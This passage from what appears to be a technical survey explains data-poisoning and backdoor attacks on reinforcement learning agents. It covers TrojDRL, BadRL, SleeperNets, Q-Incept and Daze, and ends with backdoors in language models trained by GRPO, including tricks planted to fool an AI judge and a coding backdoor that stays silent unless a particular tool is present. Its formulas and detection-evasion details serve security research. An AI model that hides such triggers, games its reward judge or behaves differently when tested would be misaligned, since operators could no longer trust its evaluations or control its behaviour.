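Behzadan and Munir measured success by how much the victim's reward fell, not by how often it took the target action. They measured that reward while the victim was playing on altered frames. Even an agent with a good policy would lose if the frames misled it, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage was in the policy itself.

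### Recovery when the rewards stay accurate

Behzadan and Munir's follow-up, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), helps to separate the two. They attacked DQN agents in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. This attacker knew the victim's weights and used the gradient-sign method to make any wrong action look best, with changes of at most 0.004. It altered each observation with a fixed probability, starting when the agent was nearly fully trained.

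When the attacker altered 20% or 40% of observations, the score fell and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, it didn't recover before the experiment ended. When tested on unaltered frames, the agents that had recovered played almost as well as unattacked agents, while those from the heavier attacks played much worse. Heavy observation poisoning can therefore damage the policy itself as well as cause bad actions on altered frames.

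The researchers suggest that the agent starts to recover once its replay buffer holds enough altered frames to learn from. It can learn how to act on these frames because its rewards are still accurate. When it misreads a frame and loses the point, it still receives a −1. Recovered agents also resisted later attacks on their observations better than agents that had never faced one.

When the rewards are false, the agent has no such correction. In Hopper, Xu and colleagues almost stopped a TD3 agent from learning by changing 1% of its rewards, whereas DQN withstood changes to 40% of its observations. The tasks, learners and sizes of change differ too much for a direct comparison, but accurate rewards plausibly explain at least part of the gap.

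### Why the method fails on policy-gradient learners

Sun and colleagues adapted the 2017 attack as the baseline for their targeted tests, in which the agent should always go right. After each step, the attacker changes the next state to

$$\check s = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_s\,\pi(a_\dagger \mid s)\bigr)$$

where $a_\dagger$ is the target action and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. They gave this attacker the learner's parameters, so that a poor replica couldn't be the reason for a failure. They also describe the original attack as using the gradient-sign method, although Behzadan and Munir used the saliency method in their main experiment.

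The baseline mostly failed, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the policy. Even if an agent is pushed to choose the target action 51% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 0.1%.

This can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker who raised the probability to 0.99 would not have this problem. CartPole and LunarLander may also have too few inputs for small changes to add up to a large effect.

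The attacker also chooses the change for its effect on the agent's next action rather than its next update. In CartPole, an agent tricked into pushing right drops the pole and gets an accurately low return, which makes that push less likely next time. The agent learns what works better from the other 49% of its actions. The baseline attacker therefore has to trick the agent again at every step, while the agent keeps learning from accurate feedback.

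### Altering states with VA2C-P

VA2C-P succeeded in the same tests when the attacker altered only states. The attacker changes the recorded states after the agent acts, so the agent chooses its actions from accurate observations but learns from altered ones.

In an actor-critic method, false states can also distort the advantage estimate, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which the agent uses as feedback. Suppose the reward is 1, the critic values both states at 50 and the discount factor is 0.99. The estimate is then 0.5, and the action becomes more likely. If the attacker changes the next state so that the critic values it at 48, the estimate becomes −1.48 and the action becomes less likely, although the reward is accurate. When the method has no critic, the attacker can't change the return this way, but it can still make the agent credit a good action to the wrong state.

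Some observation attacks therefore exploit both the network's sensitivity to its inputs and, like reward attacks, the learner's use of feedback it does not check. Behzadan and Munir's attacker relies on sensitivity to change what the agent does next. VA2C-P's attacker relies on sensitivity too, but also on the learner accepting its record of what happened as accurate.

A given attack power doesn't mean the same for states as for rewards. For rewards it is a root mean square, but for states Sun and colleagues print

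$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t \lVert s_t - \check s_t\rVert_2$$

which grows with the length of the batch. In a batch of 80, a power of 0.1 lets the attacker move every reward by 0.1 but every state by only about 0.011. If the code divides by $n$ instead, it can move every state by 0.1. In CartPole that could mean an error of 5.7 degrees in the pole's angle, almost half the tilt that ends an episode.

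At each update, the attacker in the mixed version of VA2C-P designs three poisoned batches, one altering states, one actions and one rewards, each within its own power limit. It then uses the batch that would change the policy most. This attack clearly outperforms those restricted to one kind of data, which suggests that the most vulnerable kind changes during training. If states were always the most vulnerable, for example, the mixed attack would do no better than altering states alone. But the separate power limits also influence which batch the attacker picks, since a generous limit on states makes states look vulnerable. The mixed attacker needs access to all three kinds of data and has to search for three sets of changes at every update.

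### Wrong actions in a chosen state

*Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to make an agent play normally until it reaches one particular state, where it takes a wrong action. The attacker knows the learner's parameters throughout training but doesn't control its policy or rewards, and can only make small changes to some of the frames in the training data. The paper tests the attack on PPO in two Atari games, with target states that the agents didn't meet in training.

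The method, gradient alignment, comes from research on poisoning image classifiers. The attacker defines a loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ that is low when the agent is likely to take the wrong action in the target state. For a single wanted action, it is minus the logarithm of that action's probability. The attacker can't train the agent on this loss directly, so it alters the frames until the learner's ordinary update points in a similar direction. It does this by minimising

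$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

where $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the learner's loss on the altered batch and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Even a slight alignment between the two gradients adds up over many updates. If both gradients have length 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and the cosine is 0.1, each update lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$ by about 0.001. A thousand such updates lower it by about 1, which multiplies the wrong action's probability by about 2.7. Most of each update still goes into learning the game. PPO discards old data, so the attacker has to compute new changes for each batch from the learner's current parameters.

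Breakout has four actions, and the attacker could make agents choose any of them in the target state by changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The agents' overall scores didn't fall. This was an easy test, because unpoisoned agents as a group chose all four actions about equally often in that state, which suggests that the choice mattered little.

Seaquest has 18 actions, and the target state was one where the choice seemed to matter. Unpoisoned agents moved up and right while firing 72% of the time, moved up and right without firing 6% of the time, and moved left or straight down at most 0.1% of the time each. Their average score was 1,696. The attacker altered 25% of the training data, and each result below is an average over ten agents:

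| Wanted action | Probability, changes up to 1 | Score | Probability, changes up to 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Down-left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |
| Up-right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |

The attack made the agent choose "left" 77% of the time, up from 0.1%, with changes invisible on a screen. But whenever the attacker's target action was unlike the usual one, the agent lost between a third and a half of its score. The Seaquest agents therefore did not play normally outside the target state, and an operator with a clean run for comparison would notice the loss. The attack also altered a quarter of the data, which is a lot for an attack meant to be discreet.

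An attacker who changes frames after the agent has acted on them may be detectable, because PPO stores the probability each action had when the agent chose it. Recomputing that probability from an altered frame would give a slightly different number, even before the learner has changed any weights.

In another version, a watermark over a quarter of the screen triggers the wrong action. Foley and colleagues altered 5% of the data by up to 8 levels, and agents in Breakout then chose the action the attacker wanted at least 97% of the time when the watermark was present.

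The attack failed when the attacker had to compute its changes on a different agent. In Breakout, the researchers altered all the training data by up to 8 levels, and the victim chose the attacker's intended action 0% of the time in all four cases. They suggest this was because the two agents had different starting weights and were at different stages of training.

This is compatible with the 70% transfer rate in Pong because the attacks rely on different effects transferring. In Pong, an altered frame only had to affect the output of another network that had learned from the same experience. Foley and colleagues' attacker has to push the victim's weights in a particular direction, and the changes that do this depend on the current weights. VA2C-P's black-box version avoids part of the problem by training its stand-in on every batch the victim receives.

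### A few wrong actions and a whole policy

The attack in Seaquest doesn't show that false observations can teach an agent a whole policy. The agents never encountered the target state in training, so they never received a reward that would have corrected the wrong action. To teach a policy that differs from the best one throughout the game, an attacker would have to keep the agent choosing worse actions in states it visits all the time, where accurate rewards would steer it back toward better ones.

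With reward poisoning, by contrast, it is hard to teach the agent an action in a state it rarely reaches, as in Zhang and colleagues' five-state row. An attacker who alters observations can influence behaviour in such a state through the network weights it shares with other states.

Shared weights also make the damage hard to confine. In Seaquest, the same amount of poison halved the score when the attacker wanted the agent to choose "down-left" but not when the target was "up-right", which resembles what the agent normally does. The loss therefore probably comes from the wrong action spreading to similar states, not from noise in the altered frames.

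Lu and colleagues came closer to controlling overall behaviour. Their appended messages kept PPO agents' rewards much lower during training in CartPole, Pendulum, Reacher (a robot arm) and a simplified version of Breakout. Messages chosen to help the agents made them learn faster. In CartPole, the harmful messages made updates from early and late in an episode conflict, while the helpful ones made them agree. This supports the explanation that the attack works through shared weights.

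The attacker needs extensive training beforehand to find a good message rule. The researchers trained agents from scratch under many candidate rules, compared the results and repeated the process. For CartPole this took more than 8 million agents, though only two hours on four graphics processors. The attacker never sees the victim's parameters, but it needs a simulator and a good idea of how the victim learns. When the attacker instead learned alongside a single victim, the victim eventually learned to ignore the messages.

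They also trained agents to obey messages after training. This gave the attacker nearly the best control possible, but the attacker has to keep sending the messages. As a first defence, they recommend leaving out inputs that an outsider could control, which requires someone who knows the task well enough to identify those inputs.

### Later tests of corrupted observations

No later study appears to have repeated Foley and colleagues' attack on a single state, but several have compared false observations with false rewards in fixed datasets. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) corrupts states, actions, rewards and next states separately. To corrupt states at random, it selects a sample of the data and shifts each reading in it by up to a set number of standard deviations.

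Random changes to rewards had to be 30 times larger because offline learners tend to withstand small ones. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) keeps this factor for the same reason. This doesn't show that rewards are less vulnerable to tampering, because random errors favour no particular action and largely cancel out, much like the random-time baseline that had little effect in Hopper. The 2024 paper's adversarial version doesn't single out particular actions either, since it only reverses and rescales a random sample of rewards.

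Mixed corruption has also become a standard test. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) corrupts states, actions, rewards and next states in turn, each time in a random share of the data. If each round independently corrupts 30% of the steps, 76% of steps end up with at least one false element. This procedure picks steps at random, whereas VA2C-P's mixed attacker looks for the weakest point, so a learner that withstands random corruption may still fail against a targeted attack.

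*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies an agent that learns from a corrupted dataset and then continues training in the environment, where an adversary can still interfere. In one setting, half of the states in the dataset contain random errors. The adversary in the online stage targets the environment's dynamics, unlike the attacks by Behzadan and Munir and by Foley and colleagues, which targeted observations during training.

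## Planting behaviour that appears only on a trigger

In a trigger attack, the attacker wants the agent to play normally until the trigger appears and then take an action the attacker has chosen. Most of these attacks also falsify rewards, and they provide most of the evidence on reward poisoning in Atari games. Foley and colleagues used a watermark to make Breakout agents take a chosen action even though every reward was accurate.

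### A target policy for triggered states only

Let $\tilde s$ be the observation the agent receives when the attacker adds the trigger to state $s$. The target policy is then

$$\pi_\dagger(\tilde s) = a_\dagger \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\dagger(s) = \pi^*(s)$$

where $a_\dagger$ is a single fixed action and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true task. Researchers usually report two numbers. The attack success rate is the average probability that the agent takes $a_\dagger$ when the trigger is present. The other is the agent's score without the trigger, which should match that of an unpoisoned agent.

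An attacker who wants to replace the whole policy has to outweigh the true rewards in every state the agent visits. To plant a triggered behaviour, the attacker can leave nearly all the rewards in ordinary states alone, because the agent already learns what to do there from the true rewards. The game never produces the trigger pattern, so the agent sees it only when the attacker inserts it, and no accurate rewards counteract the false ones.

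The behaviour is also easy for a network to learn because, as with "always going right", the attacker wants the agent to take the same action everywhere. Every poisoned step therefore strengthens the same link between the pattern and that action.

But the attacker needs more access, because it has to alter observations as well as rewards during training and show the agent the trigger after deployment.

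### A patch in the corner of the screen

The first attack of this kind on deep reinforcement learning agents comes from Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*. Their trigger is a small patch in the upper left corner of the latest frame. The victims learned Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber with a parallel actor-critic method. At regular intervals, the attacker adds the patch to a frame and then does one of the following:

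- **Strong targeted attack.** The attacker replaces the agent's action, half the time with the target action and half the time with a different one. It sets the reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for any other.
- **Weak targeted attack.** The attacker leaves the agent's action alone and sets the reward by the same rule.
- **Untargeted attack.** The attacker replaces the action with a random one and always sets the reward to 1, so the agent learns to act at random.

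The strong attacker could be a company that trains agents for others, and the weak one could be someone who supplies a tampered environment.

The targeted attacks needed to poison only about 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no change can exceed 2 and the average perturbation is at most 0.0005 per step. Xu and Singh's smallest perturbation for an attack on a whole policy, in Acrobot with a random target, was 0.10 per step, 200 times that limit. The untargeted attack needed more poisoned states than the targeted ones.

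To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues counted how many consecutive frames an agent survived before losing a life. These are the averages for Breakout:

| Agent | Trigger on every frame | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 | 660 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Unpoisoned | 723 | 613 |

Without the trigger, survival times varied so much within each row (standard deviations of 364 to 549) that the differences between agents mean little. With the trigger, all three poisoned agents failed almost immediately. The weak attacker did about as well as the strong one, so in Breakout the attacker didn't need to control the agent's actions.

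Kiourti and colleagues describe their false rewards as within the normal range, but that depends on which range a monitor uses. Rewards of −1 and 1 both fall within the interval to which they normalise rewards. But Breakout never takes points away, so a monitor based on the game's scoring rules would flag −1 as impossible.

The poisoned data was harder to find by examining the network. The researchers tried activation clustering, a defence from image classification that looks for unusual groups in a network's internal activity. It did not separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, even when the researchers increased the share of poisoned samples to 10%.

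### Choosing the moments that matter

TrojDRL adds its patch at regular intervals, including at moments when the agent's action makes no difference. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.003% or less by choosing the steps. Their attacker calculates how much the target action would cost the agent in each state:

$$Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a_\dagger)$$

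In Breakout, standing still does almost no harm while the ball is far away, but it may lose the agent a life when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The attacker poisons a state only if this expected harm is among the highest it has seen so far. VA2C-P uses a similar rule but ranks opportunities by how much the policy would change.

To estimate these costs, the attacker needs unlimited practice in a simulator of the clean game. Cui and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm, but their attacker knows far more about the environment than Xu and Singh's does.

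The attacker also tunes the trigger, starting from a random pattern and adjusting it until the policy's gradients on triggered and clean frames share as much information as possible. The aim, similar to that of Foley and colleagues' gradient alignment, is for ordinary training to reinforce the planted behaviour instead of erasing it. Calculating those gradients requires the victim's current policy or a good copy of it, which is hard to reconcile with the black-box label.

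The main version of BadRL also replaces the agent's actions. It rewards the target action with the smallest positive reward in the game and gives other actions the negative of that value. The table compares it with TrojDRL, apparently at the same share of poisoned steps. "Score lost" is the drop in score when the attacker uses the trigger, and "normal score" is the score without the trigger, as a share of an unpoisoned agent's score.

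| Game | Steps poisoned | BadRL: success / score lost / normal score | TrojDRL: success / score lost / normal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 99% / 88% / 99% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% / 85% / 100% | 27% / 3% / 95% |
| Q*bert | 0.002% | 100% / 76% / 94% | 35% / 5% / 78% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% / 76% / 99% | 16% / 33% / 95% |

After deployment, the attacker also chooses when to show the trigger. In Breakout, showing it on only 0.47% of frames cut the agent's score by 85%.

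TrojDRL does badly in three of the games, but it had only about a tenth of the poison its designers used. So the comparison shows that BadRL needs less poison, not that TrojDRL fails with its usual amount. BadRL's success rate also fell when the attacker could no longer replace actions, so false rewards and observations account for only part of these results.

Cui and colleagues report that the Breakout agent always obeyed the trigger after 30,000 training steps. If 0.003% of steps were poisoned, 30,000 steps would include about one poisoned step, so "training steps" here probably means something larger than single actions, such as updates on whole batches.

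### Why a fixed false reward can fail

Both attacks give the agent a fixed reward of $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other action whenever the trigger is present. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves with two counterexamples that this method can't guarantee success in every environment, however large $c$ is and however often the attacker uses it.

In the first case, the target action brings a return of $c$, while another action leads to a return of more than $2c$ when the discount factor exceeds 0.5. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where the target action ends the episode and the other action is worth 99. The fixed rule makes the target action worth $c$ and the other action worth $99 - c$, so $c$ must exceed 49.5. If the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999, $c$ must exceed 499.5.

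The second counterexample shows how a fixed reward can spoil normal play. The agent can reach its goal by a fast path or a worse, slow one. But the agent earns $c$ each time it obeys the trigger, so it may prefer the slow path, where it sees the trigger more often. Suppose the slow path takes 20 extra steps and earns 1 point less before counting trigger rewards, and the trigger appears on 1% of steps. Ignoring discounting, the agent expects to earn an extra $0.2c$ from triggers on the slow path, so that path is better once $c$ exceeds 5.

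An attacker who raises $c$ to solve the first problem therefore makes the second one worse.

### Making the false reward depend on the return

SleeperNets avoids both problems by calculating a different false reward for each triggered step. In its theoretical form, the reward is

$$\check r = \mathbb{1}[a = a_\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=a_\dagger]$ is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the expected return from the next state. The learner adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward, so the action's total value is

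$$\check r + \gamma V(s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a_\dagger]$$

The false reward cancels the return that follows the action. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, the other action now gets a false reward of −99 followed by a return of 99, for a total of 0. The target action ends the episode and gets 1, so the learner prefers it no matter how good the other action would have been.

The attacker also has to correct the reward for the step before the trigger appears, by adding $\gamma V(s) - \gamma V(\tilde s)$, the discounted difference between the state's value without the trigger and with it. The previous action then has the same value as it would without the trigger, so the agent gains nothing by taking a slower path to see more triggers.

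Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that, with both changes, a policy is optimal under the altered rewards only if it always takes the target action in triggered states and is optimal for the true task in ordinary states. A learner that maximises its return therefore does what the attacker wants in both kinds of state. But this conclusion, like Rakhsha and colleagues' argument for small environments, depends on the learner finding the optimal policy.

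In practice, the attacker doesn't know $V$, so it waits until an episode ends and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state. This total is a noisy but unbiased estimate of $V$, and using it makes the false reward depend on that episode's return. The practical version also scales the two parts of the false reward separately, so the attacker can weaken or turn off the correction for future return.

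TrojDRL and BadRL have to choose each change as the step happens. SleeperNets chooses its changes after the episode ends, so it needs access to the stored episodes on the victim's training machine. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea argue that such break-ins are common, citing a 2024 Verizon report that found 5,175 data breaches. But probably few of those breaches gave an intruder control over a training run.

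### Results in six environments

The researchers tested the attack on PPO in six environments, with three runs for each setting. They compared it with a version of TrojDRL that couldn't replace actions and a version of BadRL without the tuned trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the poisoned agent's score without the trigger as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's score, capped at 100%.

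| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% / 99% | 57% / 91% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% / 97% | 87% / 81% | 71% / 84% |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 39% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97% | 73% / 27% | 44% / 98% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 98% | 99% / 84% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 47% / 100% |

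TrojDRL does far better in Breakout and Q*bert here than in Cui and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests may use different learners and amounts of poison, but these results support the original finding that a simple patch with fixed rewards works in these games. In Car Racing, the same attack cut the agent's score to about a quarter of normal, which is the kind of damage the second counterexample predicts.

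For each attack, the researchers tried two values of $c$ and reported the better result. They also stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100%, which brought the share of poisoned steps down to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Trade BTC. A real attacker would have to keep testing the agent during training to know when to stop.

A separate test in Highway Merge complicates the explanation for these results. The researchers turned off the correction for future return in triggered states, so all three attacks changed those rewards by the same amount. SleeperNets still succeeded more than 95% of the time with 0.25% of steps poisoned. With 0.5% poisoned, it came close to 100% at $c = 20$, while TrojDRL reached 57% at $c = 40$. Its advantage in this task must therefore come from something other than that correction, such as waiting for the episode to finish or correcting the reward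 before the trigger.

Those values of $c$ are very large. In later tests by the same group, an agent's return for a whole episode of Highway Merge was about 15. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in *SleeperNets* that their false rewards can grow without limit, which would make the attack easier to detect.

### When the rewards have to look genuine

In the later tests, which kept every false reward within the range of genuine ones, SleeperNets and TrojDRL almost always failed in Highway Merge, even though the attacker could poison 10% of steps. Rathbun and colleagues also tested two Atari games in which a single action often matters. With 0.3% of steps poisoned, SleeperNets succeeded 0% of the time in Frogger and 11% in Pacman, while TrojDRL succeeded 4% and 14% of the time. Poisoning more steps didn't always help, since both attacks succeeded about 45% of the time in Frogger when the attacker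 poisoned only 0.1% of steps.

The researchers suggest that both attacks still worked in Breakout because the player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, so the attacker has little loss to outweigh. TrojDRL and BadRL also report their most detailed results for Breakout, so those results are weak evidence about games where obeying the trigger causes an immediate loss.

Forcing the agent to take the target action doesn't solve the problem. In the example where that action ends the episode, the action is still worth far less than the alternative, so taking it more often only gives the agent more evidence that it is worse.

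Q-Incept, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose instead, falsifies the record of which action the agent took. The attacker trains its own DQN on the agent's experience to find steps where the agent acted well. At such a step, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action, so the learner credits the target action with the good outcome. In the example, the target action now appears to be worth 100, which is the 99 that followed the other action plus a false reward of 1.

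Against PPO agents, Q-Incept reached a 100% success rate in five of seven environments, including Frogger and Pacman, without a large loss in normal play. It reached 62% in Highway Merge, and its success in the network defence task depended on the false actions described earlier. An attacker who can change rewards only within their genuine range therefore can't count on planting a behaviour, even with control over the observations.

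Cleaning the observations may not help either. State sanitisation learns from a set of clean frames what normal observations look like and removes whatever doesn't fit. In Q*bert, it reduced Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while keeping the agent's score high. The attacker then passed its trigger through the same cleaning process and trained the agent to respond to what was left. After that, no setting of the defence both stopped the attack and preserved the agent's score.

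*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack by someone who publishes a simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards that its users calculate. When the trigger appears and the agent doesn't choose the target action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, which usually lowers the agent's return. If the agent does choose the target action, the simulator instead carries out an action that the agent would normally have taken. The agent therefore learns from the true rewards to choose the target action when the trigger appears.

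The researchers report that Daze matched or outperformed earlier attacks in Atari and MuJoCo tasks, and that a planted behaviour carried over to a real wheeled robot. Neither a range check nor recomputing the rewards from what happened in the simulator would detect this attack. To detect it, an operator would have to replay the agent's actions in a trusted simulator and compare the resulting states.

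### Planted behaviour in language models

Developers also use policy-gradient methods to train language models to reason. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO with a rule-based score uses no human preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. But in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues still plant a trigger by adding a small amount of poisoned data to the training set, without modifying the program that checks the answers.

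An attacker can also plant the behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a language model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 500 attempts and writes eight answers per prompt, about one group in 63 will include that answer, so training can reinforce it. If the model never gives it, no reward can make it more common. Atari agents have at most 18 actions and try them all by chance, so an attacker who falsifies their rewards rarely has this problem.

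*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites a finding by Khalifa and colleagues that a behaviour resurfaces in reinforcement learning if about 1% of the earlier fine-tuning examples contain it. The study itself planted 14 ways of fooling an AI judge, each in 0.3% to 4% of the examples, then trained the model with the judge's verdict as its only reward. A trick could spread only if the model tried it and the judge accepted it.

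GRPO reinforces such tricks more strongly on hard prompts, where they succeed and honest attempts fail, because it scales each reward by how much the rewards in the group vary. If one answer in eight receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, that answer's advantage is about 2.6. If half the answers receive a reward of 1, each of those has an advantage of only 1.

None of these attackers falsifies a reward after the training system calculates it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the judge makes its own mistakes, so the problem is more like a badly written reward function.

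Later training with sound rewards doesn't necessarily remove a planted behaviour. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in language models that write code. This made the models worse at ordinary tasks, and further training with reinforcement learning restored their performance but left the backdoor in place. In one set of runs, the attack success rate was 95.5% after six training steps and 96.2% after twelve. One version of the backdoor worked only in a particular coding program and only when a tool called CronList was available. Its success rate was zero without the tool, so an operator who tested the model that way would have seen nothing wrong.
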